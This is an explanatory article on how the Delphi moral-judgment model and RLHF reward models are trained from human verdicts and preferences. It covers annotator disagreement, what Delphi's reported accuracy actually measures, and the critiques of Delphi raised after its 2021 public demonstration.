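# Moral Classifiers and Preference-Trained Reward Models: Delphi and RLHF Compared

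## What is the difference between a moral verdict and a preference as training data?

A moral verdict is a label, such as "wrong", "okay" or "good", that someone gives to one situation on its own. A preference is a choice between two options, such as two answers. Researchers collect both in large numbers because a model can learn something about how people judge from either one. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presents Delphi, a model trained on verdicts that takes a short description of an act and returns a moral judgment on it. AI companies use preferences to build reward models, which score a chat assistant's responses to guide its training.

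### Language models and fine-tuning

Both designs start from a language model, a program that takes some text and gives a probability to each possible next word (or piece of a word). After "The doctor told her the", it might give 20% to "truth" and 3% to "time". Developers train the program on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that it gives more probability to the word that actually came next. To write, the program picks a next word, adds it to the text and repeats.

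Such a program can continue almost any text, but this training does not select for continuations that people would approve of. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on examples that people have chosen or labelled for some purpose. For example, fine-tuning on a few thousand film reviews marked "favourable" or "unfavourable" adjusts the parameters until the model puts high probability on the right mark for a review it was not trained on.

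The labels come from annotators, some of them crowdworkers who do small paid tasks online and others contractors whom a company selects and instructs. Neither the annotators who judge chat models' output nor those who labeled Delphi's data are a cross-section of any country. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that developers want annotators for chat models to be well educated and to have excellent English. Delphi's annotators were mostly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, according to the journal version of the Delphi work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

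### One lie, two labels

Suppose a woman visits a seriously ill friend, who asks how she looks. The friend looks dreadful, but the visitor tells her she looks much better than last week.

To collect a moral verdict, a researcher describes an act in one line, such as "telling a sick friend that she looks better when she does not", and asks annotators to label it "okay" or "wrong". Annotators are not told whether the friend had asked for honesty or was about to decide on an operation, so they fill the gap with whatever they imagine. The researcher can add the missing detail, but that makes a new item with its own label. Small additions can change the verdict. Among the outputs that Jiang and colleagues print, Delphi rates "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong.

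A verdict also records only the outcome of a judgment. Jiang and colleagues describe a case similar to the hospital lie, "lying to protect my loved one's feelings", as a clash between the norms against lying and against hurting the people one loves. The label "okay" doesn't show how close the call was or why the annotator made it.

A preference is collected differently. The visitor describes the scene to a chat assistant and asks whether she did wrong, and the assistant writes two replies. The soothing reply assures her that she was kind and has nothing to feel guilty about. The frank reply grants that she meant well, adds that her friend may soon need someone who is honest with her, and suggests some words for the next visit. An annotator reads both and marks the better one in what is called a pairwise comparison.

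The annotator has now judged two replies, and the lie only indirectly. Someone who thinks the lie is fine may still pick the frank reply because it is more useful. Someone who thinks it wrong may pick the soothing one because they feel that a woman who is losing a friend does not need a lecture. The position paper *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) lists factual accuracy, conciseness, empathy and tone among the things that people weigh differently when they compare responses. In one of its examples, a request for blue cocktail recipes, one annotator preferred the reply that went straight to the ingredients and another preferred the reply with a chatty introduction. Such considerations also affect the choice between the soothing and the frank reply, and the recorded preference does not separate them from the annotator's moral judgment.

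Developers have a practical reason to ask for comparisons. People are inconsistent when they rate quality with a number, and asking them which of two outputs is better avoids this problem, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains.

Acts and replies can each be judged either alone or in pairs. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) lists "good" or "bad" ratings beside pairwise choices as feedback that developers can use to train an assistant. Delphi's training data, the Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million items, of which 28,296 (under 2%) compare the moral acceptability of two situations. Two separate choices therefore distinguish the designs: whether annotators judge an act or a reply about it, and whether they judge it alone or against another.

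### What a model learns from each

A moral classifier is a model that predicts the verdict people would give on a described situation. Its training penalises it for putting too little probability on the label that the annotator gave. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, which for a single label is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln(probability of the given label)

Suppose the model initially gives "okay" a probability of 0.6 and "wrong" a probability of 0.4 for the hospital lie. If the annotator's label is "okay", the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If the label is "wrong", the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which is 0.11 when the model gives the annotator's label a probability of 0.9 and approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. The loss is largest when the model is confident in the other label, reaching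 4.6 when it gives the annotator's label a probability of only 0.01.

When ten annotators label the same lie and seven choose "okay", researchers can train on all ten labels or only on the majority's choice. With all ten, the average cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives "okay" a probability of 0.7. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.9. A soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each option, gives the same result. If researchers take a majority vote first and keep only "okay", the loss is lowest at a probability of 1, and the three dissenting labels have no effect on the model.

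A reward model instead takes a question and one reply and returns a single number. During training it scores both replies to the visitor's question, then is adjusted to raise the score of the one the annotator chose relative to the other. The size of the adjustment depends on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers one reply to the other. Only the difference matters, so if the soothing reply scores 1.3 and the frank reply 0.4, adding a hundred to both doesn't affect the training.

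A preference-trained reward model's scale has no natural zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the developers of InstructGPT, an early assistant trained this way, set one by shifting all the scores until replies written by their own annotators averaged zero. A classifier's 0.9 on "okay" can be interpreted on its own, but a reward of 1.3 means only that the model ranks this reply above others with lower scores, and all of them could be bad advice.

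### Disagreement and annotator error

The three annotators who labelled the lie "wrong" did so for different reasons. One believes that friends owe each other the truth, especially at the end of life, so her label reflects a disagreement in moral judgment. Another read the line too fast and thought that the sick friend was lying. He would withdraw his label on a second look, so it is an annotator error. The third pictured a patient about to refuse an operation and judged that false comfort could harm her. He made no mistake, but he was judging a different scene. Xu and colleagues count this kind of ambiguity as legitimate variation and use "error" only for sloppiness, misread instructions or a faulty interface.

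The three labels look the same in the training data. A label that matches the majority can also result from error. For example, an annotator who clicks "okay" on every item to finish sooner agrees with the majority here by chance.

When a task has an answer key, as arithmetic does, researchers can identify wrong answers no matter how many people give them. Errors are harder to identify in tasks about the meaning of sentences. Xu and colleagues cite an item in which 100 annotators judged whether "Advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a sentence about technological advances coming in waves. Eighty-two answered that it follows, 17 that it neither follows nor conflicts, and one that the two conflict. The one "conflict" answer is probably a mistake, but the 17 have a point, because a general pattern need not hold for electronics in particular. Annotators can at least check their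 answers against the wording of the sentences.

For moral items, no text or measurement would oblige all ten annotators to agree on whether the visitor's lie was wrong. A majority vote shows what most of them think, but treating the minority as mistaken would require a correct answer to check against, which nobody has.

One way around the problem is to have annotators review their own labels. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 500 sentence pairs of the kind just described. Four annotators labelled every pair and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations again, without names, and marked which ones made sense. A label counted as an error if the annotators who had given it rejected every explanation they had written for it. The annotators upheld 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations, or 89%. Removing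 the errors raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some variation remained, with an average of 1.5 different labels per pair, down from about 1.8.

These figures do not give an error rate for ordinary data, since Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their pairs from a pool that had already attracted conflicting labels. The procedure is also slow, at about 41 hours per annotator for 500 pairs. Applying it to ethics would raise a more serious problem, because its test for error is whether annotators stand by their own labels after reading each other's explanations. If the woman who labelled the lie "wrong" reads a colleague's note, "the friend wanted company, not a diagnosis", and withdraws her label, the test counts that label as an error, though she might well say she had changed her mind. Under the same test, someone who labels an act "wrong" out of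 prejudice, and on reflection stands by the label, has made no error.

Comparisons have the same problem. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) warn that feedback is often noisy, inconsistent or biased, particularly when the responses are complex. Xu and colleagues, citing an analysis by Zhang and colleagues, report that annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, and that pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. These figures cover all topics in the data, not only moral ones. Xu and colleagues also concede that nobody can yet reliably separate error from other sources of disagreement.

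Disagreement is also different from shared indifference. Delphi's data include a neutral class, "discretionary", for acts that are up to the individual, and some preference datasets allow a tie. Averaging can make ten annotators who all consider the lie discretionary look the same as five who call it okay and five who call it wrong, although only the first group agrees.

### Delphi and the reward models

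Delphi is the clearest large example of the verdict design, and it is now mostly of historical interest. A user types in a situation or a question about one, and Delphi returns a class (positive, discretionary or negative) with a short phrase such as "it's rude". Jiang and colleagues counted more than four million queries to the public demonstration. Their stated aim was descriptive (to predict what people judge to be right) rather than normative (to establish what is right), and they released the Norm Bank without endorsing its judgments. The 2025 journal version still presents Delphi as an experiment that is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

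Users don't see reward models, which are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To train InstructGPT, its developers first fine-tuned a language model on replies that annotators had written. Annotators then ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to the same request, and the developers trained a reward model on pairs of replies taken from these rankings. Finally, the language model wrote new replies, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. According to Xu and colleagues, learning from preferences had become the standard way to align language models by 2025.

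The reward model replaces the annotators in that last step, so people don't have to judge every new reply. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls it an imperfect stand-in, especially on material unlike its training data. This matters for moral questions because annotators compare answers to all kinds of requests, most of which have nothing to do with morality. If few annotators compared replies about lying to the sick, the score for the soothing reply depends largely on what the model has generalised from other subjects. The annotators' preferences are facts about what they chose, but RLHF uses scores based on them as a target for how the assistant should behave.

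What does it mean for Delphi to be accurate when its test labels come from the same kind of annotators as its training labels? Which objections to predicting moral verdicts still hold after the replies from Delphi's developers? How are annotators' choices combined into a reward model's score, what happens to the views of annotators in the minority, and how much moral judgment can the score capture? Developers can also turn verdicts into comparisons or use both together. Does that fix the weaknesses of each design or preserve them?

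## How was Delphi built, and what does its accuracy measure?

For Delphi's original training, Jiang and colleagues collected no new verdicts but rewrote the entries of four existing datasets as questions and answers and fine-tuned a language model on them. Their reported accuracy of 92.8% is the share of a sample of Delphi's answers that human raters found plausible. When Delphi must choose among three classes and match an annotator's label, its accuracy is 80.4%.

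### Verdicts instead of rules

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi bottom-up, from many people's verdicts on particular cases. They contrast this with a top-down approach, in which a program applies written moral principles such as Kant's categorical imperative, the Golden Rule or Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

Jiang and colleagues' practical reason was that principles conflict, as they do over the hospital lie, and a program that has only the rules cannot resolve the conflict. They also point to the history of AI, in which early programs built on logical rules proved brittle and later systems that learned from examples did much better. In the preprint, they wrote that AI in its current form could not follow abstract directives. In the journal version, they wrote only that applying abstract rules in complex situations is challenging for AI. Chat assistants now routinely follow long written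 instructions, so this reason is somewhat weaker than it was.

Jiang and colleagues also had an ethical reason for training Delphi on people's verdicts instead of general moral principles. People disagree about those principles, so researchers who picked a set would be building their own values into the system. Using verdicts from many people leaves researchers less to decide, although Jiang and colleagues concede that they still made some value-laden choices, including which data to use. They included a dataset of offensive posts because they wanted to reduce racism and sexism in the model, a goal they had before they looked at anyone's verdicts.

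Jiang and colleagues took Delphi's philosophical foundation from John Rawls, who proposed a "decision procedure for ethics" in 1951. A researcher would present many moral situations to many people, look for patterns in their judgments, state the patterns as general principles, which Rawls called explications, and apply those principles to new cases. Looking for patterns that many people share should filter out personal quirks. Jiang and colleagues like the procedure partly because it does not depend on whether moral truths exist. If they do, the filtering may converge on them, and if they don't, it still shows what people believe in common. Rawls never carried out the procedure, and the cognitive scientists who tried it some fifty years later did so only in small laboratory studies.

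Delphi carries out only part of the procedure. It learns patterns from verdicts and extends them to new cases, but it produces no explications, because the patterns exist only as the values of billions of parameters. Nobody can extract a principle from Delphi and evaluate it, as the later version of Rawls's method requires. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that ethics has to "work from both ends", with principles correcting prejudiced judgments and judgments correcting bad principles. Jiang and colleagues agree that a purely bottom-up model will copy its annotators' shared prejudices, and they later built a variant, Delphi-Hybrid, that adds written rules.

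### From four datasets to 1.7 million items

Most of the Norm Bank comes from Social Chemistry, which Maxwell Forbes and colleagues published in 2020. They gathered 104,000 situations from two Reddit forums (one where people ask whether they behaved badly, another for confessions), the Dear Abby advice column and a collection of short everyday stories. Annotators read the situations and wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, each pairing a judgment with an action, such as "it's rude" with "running the blender at 5am". Each rule also has tags for attributes such as legality, cultural pressure and whether the action is good, discretionary or bad. Because the annotators wrote the actions as well as the judgments, the data lean towards acts that somebody had a rule about.

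Delphi's training uses the short scenarios from the commonsense morality part of ETHICS, a five-part benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. In each scenario, a character describes something they did in one or two sentences, and a label marks the action as acceptable or not. ETHICS excludes divisive subjects, such as mercy killing and capital punishment, by design.

Moral Stories, by Denis Emelin and colleagues, consists of seven-sentence stories. Each has a norm, a situation, an intention, an action that fulfils the intention while following the norm, an action that fulfils it by breaking the norm, and a consequence for each action. Crowdworkers wrote everything except the norms, which come from Social Chemistry, the largest source, so the two sources are not independent.

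Social Bias Frames, by Maarten Sap and colleagues, contains social media posts annotated for offensive and lewd content. Jiang and colleagues rephrased each post as the act of saying or posting it.

Jiang and colleagues then used templates to put all four sources into the same form. Free-form items describe or ask about an act. For example, the Social Chemistry action "change plans if there's a good reason" becomes four items, all with the answer "It's okay". One gives the action as it stands, another asks "Can I change plans if there's a good reason?", and the other two repeat these with the original situation attached, in which someone is annoyed at a spontaneous change of plans. An action from Moral Stories can appear in six forms, because the templates can add the character's intention as well as the situation. The researchers also varied the grammar ("eating pizza", "ate pizza", "eat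 pizza") so that Delphi's answer would depend less on phrasing.

In the yes/no items, Delphi judges whether a moral statement is right. For example, the rule "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" becomes an item with the answer "Yes, it's ok". A partly automatic procedure then reverses the judgment, producing a statement that turning down such trips is wrong, with the answer "No, it's ok". About half of the 477,514 yes/no items are reversals like this, which no annotator wrote.

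The total of 1.7 million therefore overstates how many judgments people made. Social Chemistry supplies 971,620 of the 1,164,810 free-form items and the yes/no items too. That is about 87% of the Norm Bank, and about five items for each of its 292,000 rules. Moral Stories supplies 144,000 items, which would come from 24,000 actions if each appears in all six forms. ETHICS (20,948 items) and Social Bias Frames (28,242) have two forms each, which makes about 25,000 more originals. On this rough count, some 340,000 human judgments stand behind 1.64 million free-form and yes/no items, or about one in five. (The comparisons of two situations make up the rest.)

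The copies teach the model to give the same answer to different wordings, but if an annotator misread a situation and wrote a bad rule, that rule enters the training data about five times. The copies that leave out the situation cause a subtler problem, because they apply the annotator's verdict on an action in a particular story to the action alone.

### The labels and the model

Every free-form item has one of Delphi's three classes and a short phrase. The phrase can describe an act as rude or kind, deny permission ("you are not allowed to smoke on a flight") or state a duty. In Social Chemistry, the source of Delphi's finer vocabulary, the phrase is the annotator's own wording. The other three sources have no such wording, so Jiang and colleagues wrote a list of phrases and sampled from it to match each item's class.

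Social Chemistry is also the only source with a discretionary class. The other three label acts as good or bad, even when most people would call them a matter of choice. For example, in one Moral Stories item, Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags. The item is labeled positive because it is the moral action in its story, but a Social Chemistry annotator might well have called it discretionary. Delphi has to learn both conventions from the same training set.

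Delphi starts from Unicorn, a version of Google's T5-11B language model fine-tuned on a suite of commonsense tests. T5-11B has 11 billion parameters and treats every task as turning one text into another. Delphi's developers chose Unicorn because they thought moral judgments depend on knowing how the world works. For example, judging that a child shouldn't touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing that metal conducts electricity.

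Jiang and colleagues then trained this model on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours, in 400,000 steps of 16 items each. Delphi writes its answer as text, first the class and then the phrase, with markers around each so that a program can separate them. A yes/no answer works the same way, with agreement or disagreement as the class. For example, the intended reply to "women cannot be scientists" is to disagree and add "no, women can". The code is public. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues offer the Norm Bank through a request form and the trained models by e-mail, according to the project's repository, *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*.

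The commonsense stage made little difference to accuracy. A Delphi trained directly from T5-11B reached the same 80.4% on the three classes, and differed by 0.2 points when only good and bad counted. The much smaller T5-large reached 80.0% on the three classes. A larger model improved the other measures by only a point or two.

### What the 92.8% counts

Delphi's headline accuracy of 92.8% is based on judgments by workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Jiang and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples from the free-form and yes/no modes and had three annotators judge whether the phrase Delphi wrote for each was plausible. An answer counted as correct if at least two of the three accepted it. The 92.8% is the average of Delphi's scores in free-form mode (91.2%) and yes/no mode (94.3%).

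| Measure (accuracy in %) | Delphi | Always the commonest answer | GPT-3 with 30 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form, three classes | 80.4 | 40.6 | 49.9 |
| Free-form, positive and discretionary merged | 93.5 | 66.1 | 68.9 |
| Free-form phrase, automatic check | 94.6 | – | 78.8 |
| Free-form phrase, human raters | 91.2 | – | 83.9 |
| Yes/no, agree or disagree | 98.0 | 50.0 | 82.2 |
| Yes/no phrase, human raters | 94.3 | – | 81.6 |
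| Headline: average of the two human ratings | 92.8 | – | 82.8 |

The main text of the journal version describes the 92.8% as the rate at which Delphi's predictions match crowdworkers' labels. The methods section describes the plausibility ratings, which are a different test. For the hospital lie, "it's okay", "it's kind" and "it's understandable" could all pass as plausible, perhaps even to someone who would have written "it's wrong".

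The raters were not simply lenient, though. They accepted slightly fewer of Delphi's free-form phrases than the 94.6% that passed an automatic check, which counts only whether Delphi's phrase is on the same side (good or bad) as the annotator's. But they accepted more from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which scored 78.8% on the automatic check and 83.9% with the raters after seeing 30 examples. Delphi's lead over GPT-3 was therefore 15.8 points on the automatic check and 7.3 points with the raters.

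The 80.4% is the stricter figure because Delphi has to choose the annotator's class from three. Always guessing the most common class would give 40.6%. Jiang and colleagues argue that the line between positive and discretionary is blurred. They give the example of "eating apples", which is a good thing to do but which Delphi calls discretionary. Merging the two classes raises accuracy to 93.5%, so about two thirds of Delphi's errors on the three classes were confusions between positive and discretionary. Some of these probably reflect the mixed conventions in the data, as with Mike and his boxing.

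Merging is reasonable if the aim is to test whether Delphi can spot bad acts. But it makes the test easier, since always guessing the larger class now scores 66.1%. It also ignores the difference between good acts and merely permitted ones. Someone who asks whether she ought to visit a sick friend wants to know which of the two visiting would be, yet an answer that confuses them would still count as correct.

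The 98.0% accuracy on yes/no statements needs the most caution. The procedure that made the statements reversed about half of them, so a model can do well by learning which judgments usually go with which actions and noticing when a statement has the wrong one. That is a real skill, but it is easier than judging an action when no judgment is supplied.

All of these figures come from the validation set, which Jiang and colleagues also used to decide when to stop training. On the separate test set, Delphi scored 79.6% on the three classes and 93.0% with the raters, so the stopping rule did not inflate the validation figures much.

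Testing Delphi on held-out items guards against memorisation, but those items came from the same datasets as the training items, with the same labelling conventions and templates. The raters who judged the phrases were also crowdworkers, and Jiang and colleagues did not record their age or gender. Delphi's accuracy therefore measures how well it predicts the judgments of people much like its annotators. If those people share a prejudice, Delphi scores higher by repeating it. Jiang and colleagues tested for such prejudices separately, using statements about human rights.

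### New situations and smaller training sets

Jiang and colleagues also wrote a harder test of 259 situations, starting from simple acts and adding details that might change the verdict. For example, Delphi and GPT-3 both gave a negative verdict on mowing the lawn at night, but only Delphi's verdict changed when the person lived in the middle of nowhere. Delphi got 88.7% right, while GPT-3 got 75.4% with three examples in its prompt and 72.6% with thirty.

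Both versions of the paper report that Delphi beat GPT-3 by 16.1 points, but that is its lead over GPT-3's weaker setting. Its lead over the better setting is 13.3 points. The people who built Delphi also wrote the test set, which is small enough that the choice of situations could by chance move Delphi's score by about four points either way. A 13-point lead is still too large to be due to chance alone. The journal version adds that when the context changed, Delphi's answers always shifted in the same direction as people's. Agreement was 74.5% when the size of the shift was also counted.

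Another set of experiments trained the smaller T5-large model on different amounts of data. Accuracy was 86.9% with 0.1% of the Norm Bank, about 1,400 items, and 93.2% with all of it. The other 1.39 million items thus added 6.3 points. This fits the estimate that many of them are copies, though the gains from adding data also shrink when every item is new.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of training example. Jiang and colleagues trained one model only on bare acts such as "speaking", which make up about 7% of the data, and it reached 87.1%. Another model, trained on a random 1% of the data that included acts in context such as "speaking loudly in a library", reached 89.7%. A model learns little from bare acts about how circumstances change a verdict, so adding more of them does not help much.

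Delphi's training also carried over to related tasks. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Delphi, T5-11B and Unicorn on 100 examples from each part of ETHICS, including justice, duty, virtue and overall welfare. Delphi did better in each case, by between 2.5% and 100.9%. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 40% accuracy would count as 100%. On two hate speech datasets, again with 100 examples, it beat the best alternative by about 4% and 6%.

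### General models since Delphi

Jiang and colleagues took GPT-3's results as a sign that models need explicit moral training. Without examples, GPT-3 scored 60.2%. They calculated this score without human raters. They attached a description of each possible class to the act, took the combination to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability, and averaged its scores on the merged free-form classes (52.3%) and the yes/no statements (68.1%). Delphi averages 95.8% on the same two measures, so comparing 60.2% with 92.8% slightly understates the gap.

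Format accounted for part of the gap. Thirty examples raised GPT-3's score by 14 points on yes/no statements and by nearly 17 on the merged classes, without retraining. Later models needed less help, and the journal version reports 79.4% for GPT-3.5 and 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training and alignment do not fully equip a model to predict people's moral judgments. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a model tested without examples is not shown the Norm Bank's conventions.

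Researchers now usually test general models with a prompt alone. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), for example, asks models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 to state how confident they are that a behaviour is unacceptable and then write "Acceptable" or "Unacceptable". These tests differ from Delphi's, so their scores cannot be compared directly with its 92.8%, but they show where general models have become strong.

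Language models are strongest at predicting what people in general think. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared models' estimates of how Americans judge everyday behaviour with the actual consensus. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in people's judgments and GPT-5's for 91%, and the models came closer to the consensus than nearly all individual people did. Neither needed a Norm Bank, which is strong evidence against the claim that a model must have a dedicated dataset of moral judgments, at least for everyday norms in the United States. GPT-4.5 had a lower average error than GPT-5, and the models' remaining errors were systematic.

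Results on Delphi's own sources are more mixed. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on 100 items from each of three datasets. All the models scored 100% on Moral Stories, where the right and wrong actions were written to contrast, and between 67% and 84% on ETHICS. The average on Social Chemistry was 30.9%, but that task used five classes based on moral foundations, a psychological theory that groups moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness and loyalty. Delphi never had to classify norms by kind, which is a different task from judging whether an act is good.

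Context remains difficult for some models. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) tested models on three-way judgments about six kinds of action and found average alignment with people of only about 0.44 to 0.46, compared with about 0.33 for random guessing. The models included Llama 8B, a small model that often failed to answer in the required form, and Qwen 80B, which was much steadier. Stronger models are available, so the result is better evidence about prompting mid-sized models than about the limits of the method.

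Fine-tuned models can still outperform prompted ones when the task is to apply one particular labelling scheme. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) compared prompted models with a fine-tuned BERT, a much older and smaller model, at detecting moral content in a collection of Reddit comments. BERT had an F1 score of 0.81, and the Claude and GPT models scored between 0.71 and 0.77. F1 combines the share of moral comments a model finds with the share of its flagged comments that are correct. The Claude models found most of the moral comments but also flagged many that annotators had labelled neutral. Delphi's advantage over GPT-4 may likewise have come partly from training on over a million examples of how the Norm Bank assigns its labels.

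A model can also predict people's verdicts without sharing them. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models a moral foundations survey and compared their answers with those of a nationally representative sample. The models' answers differed from people's, and more capable models differed more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related pattern in dilemmas about self-driving cars, where larger models almost always side with the majority, while people's own choices are more evenly spread.

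A model's own verdicts can also change with the emotional tone of the question. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that positive emotion in the prompt made models more accepting of an act and negative emotion made them less accepting, reversing up to 20% of yes-or-no judgments. More capable models were affected less. A general model may therefore answer "How would most people judge this?" differently from "Is this wrong?" Delphi was trained to answer both questions by predicting what an annotator would write.

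## What did critics say against Delphi, and how good are the replies?

The Allen Institute for AI released the Delphi preprint and a public demonstration on 14 October 2021. Visitors soon found bad verdicts, and journalists reported them. A more lasting criticism came from researchers who objected to the task itself and would have done so even if every verdict had looked sensible.

### The public demonstration

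Some of the failures were merely silly. In an article for the Carnegie Council, the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan list Delphi's verdicts on Christmas spending for one's own children. It rated $15 as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. The first version also condemned mashing potatoes violently to feed one's children. Allen and Karlan attribute these verdicts to Delphi blending opinions about situations described in similar words, so that crowdworkers' dislike of violence carried over to mashing potatoes.

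Other verdicts changed with details that should not matter. The Japan Times reported in November 2021 that Joseph Austerweil, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, had asked Delphi whether to kill one person to save others. The answer was no for saving one person, yes for saving 100 and no for saving 101. In the 2022 revision of their preprint, Jiang and colleagues list similar cases, in which Delphi rated practising the drums okay at 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and genocide wrong but okay "if it creates jobs". They explain that this kind of training does not force a model to treat similar inputs alike, and that a phrase which usually accompanies good acts can flip the verdict on a terrible one.

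Many visitors were looking for failures, so these examples don't give an error rate. They do show a kind of error that the 92.8% figure could easily fail to reflect, because the test items came from the same sources as the training items, and few people write rules of thumb that involve both genocide and employment.

Delphi's best-known offensive output rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. The wording suggests that the output came from the mode that compared two inputs, because answers in that mode took the form "X is more morally acceptable than Y", whereas the other modes judged one input at a time. But a visitor could also have typed the whole ranking as a statement for Delphi to accept or reject.

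Delphi's mode for comparing two inputs was trained on Scruples, a dataset in which annotators saw two actions and picked the less ethical one. A model trained on such choices learns to pick one of any two inputs, including two that nobody should rank. Jiang and colleagues later wrote that comparing inputs was not Delphi's intended use. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) report in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that the demonstration stopped offering the mode. Removing it ended the forced rankings but not the prejudice, since Delphi also rejected some single statements that poor or homeless people have particular human rights.

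Within days the team also added a disclaimer to the website, and soon afterwards it required visitors to tick three boxes accepting terms and conditions before they could ask anything, as Allen and Karlan recount in the Carnegie Council article. The team also updated the software to prevent racist and sexist verdicts. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) report in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* that an early version answered "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", which caused outrage in the press, while version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable". They cite a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal in all or most. Legality is a separate question from morality, but a country so divided over one is unlikely to agree on the other, and neither of Delphi's answers reflects that division.

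### One critique in two versions

Zeerak Talat, Hagen Blix and four co-authors, most of whom work on language technology, wrote the most thorough critique of Delphi. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) responded to the Delphi preprint within weeks and dealt with Delphi alone. The 2022 conference version treats Delphi as the most prominent attempt at a general task, predicting moral judgments from text, and extends the critique to ETHICS, one of Delphi's source datasets.

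In 2021, Talat and colleagues objected to training a morality model on crowdsourced data "with no ethical framework", which leaves open whether a framework would help. Parts of the ETHICS dataset have one, because their labels follow a named theory such as utilitarianism. When Talat and colleagues widened their criticism beyond Delphi in 2022, they concluded instead that training a model to make moral judgments is incompatible with ethics as a social process, and that any such model is unsafe "at any accuracy".

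The later version also drops the 2021 section on diversity. In it, Talat and colleagues counted 16 uses of "diverse" in the Delphi preprint and asked whether the word referred to the annotators' moral views, their backgrounds or the content of the examples. They found no evidence for the claim about backgrounds and noted that nobody had asked the workers about their moral attitudes. This was a good criticism, but the section describes the raters who judged Delphi's answers as if they had labelled the Norm Bank.

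Four arguments appear in both versions. The first is that a model of this kind can at best mimic the population that supplied its labels. The second is that an averaged judgment becomes normative once a system presents it as an answer. The third is that conflicting judgments don't form a single ethical system, and the fourth is that nobody is accountable for the model's answers.

### Predicting one population

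The mimicry argument starts from the training objective. As the hospital lie example showed, a model trained on every annotator's label has the lowest loss when it assigns each judgment a probability equal to the share of annotators who chose it. A perfect model would therefore reproduce a poll of the annotators, taken when they labeled the data. Talat and colleagues argue that nobody should expect more from it, and certainly not a general sense of ethics.

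Critics add that Delphi predicts judgments about sentences, which may differ from judgments about situations. They cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. Whoever writes the sentence has also decided which details matter, and a comparison published in 2026 suggests that this helps models. Six leading language models generally outperformed non-experts on standard written vignettes, but the result reversed when the relevant details were mixed with irrelevant ones.

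Jiang and colleagues have largely conceded the argument about mimicry. Their first preprint presented Delphi as a unified model of descriptive ethics, while the journal version presents it as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants. Mimicry is no objection to this more modest project, since a poll is also useful only as a guide to the people it samples.

Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada tested which population Delphi resembled. They gave it three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlook, rewritten as statements and scenarios that it could judge.

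The first questionnaire has 44 items on three moral concerns: autonomy (personal rights and freedoms), community, and divinity (purity and religious order). Fraser and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each item, half on whether an act was right or wrong and half on whether a consideration was morally relevant. A prompt earned one point if Delphi's answer supported the concern, half a point if it was neutral, and none if it opposed the concern. Autonomy scored highest, followed by divinity and then community.

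The second questionnaire covers moral foundations theory. Delphi agreed with every concrete statement in it, including statements that express opposing values, and rejected nearly all the direct negations. Fraser and colleagues therefore added milder opposites, such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history", and measured how consistently Delphi rejected them. Care and fairness scored highest and loyalty lowest.

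The third tests two parts of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good. Delphi scored perfectly on treating everyone's welfare as equally important, but it did not agree with any scenario in which someone harms one person for the greater good.

Fraser and colleagues compared this profile with published surveys, in which younger Americans rely mainly on autonomy, liberals value care and fairness above the other foundations, and Democrats are more likely than Republicans to endorse equal concern for everyone. According to the available records, Delphi's annotators were young, white and well educated. Fraser and colleagues found that Delphi tends to mirror the groups who labelled its data.

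The evidence for this is indirect. Nobody gave the annotators the questionnaires, and none of the source datasets records their politics, so Fraser and colleagues infer a liberal leaning from other research on Mechanical Turk workers. They also tested version 1.0.4, whose answers reflect the Delphi team's corrections as well as the Norm Bank.

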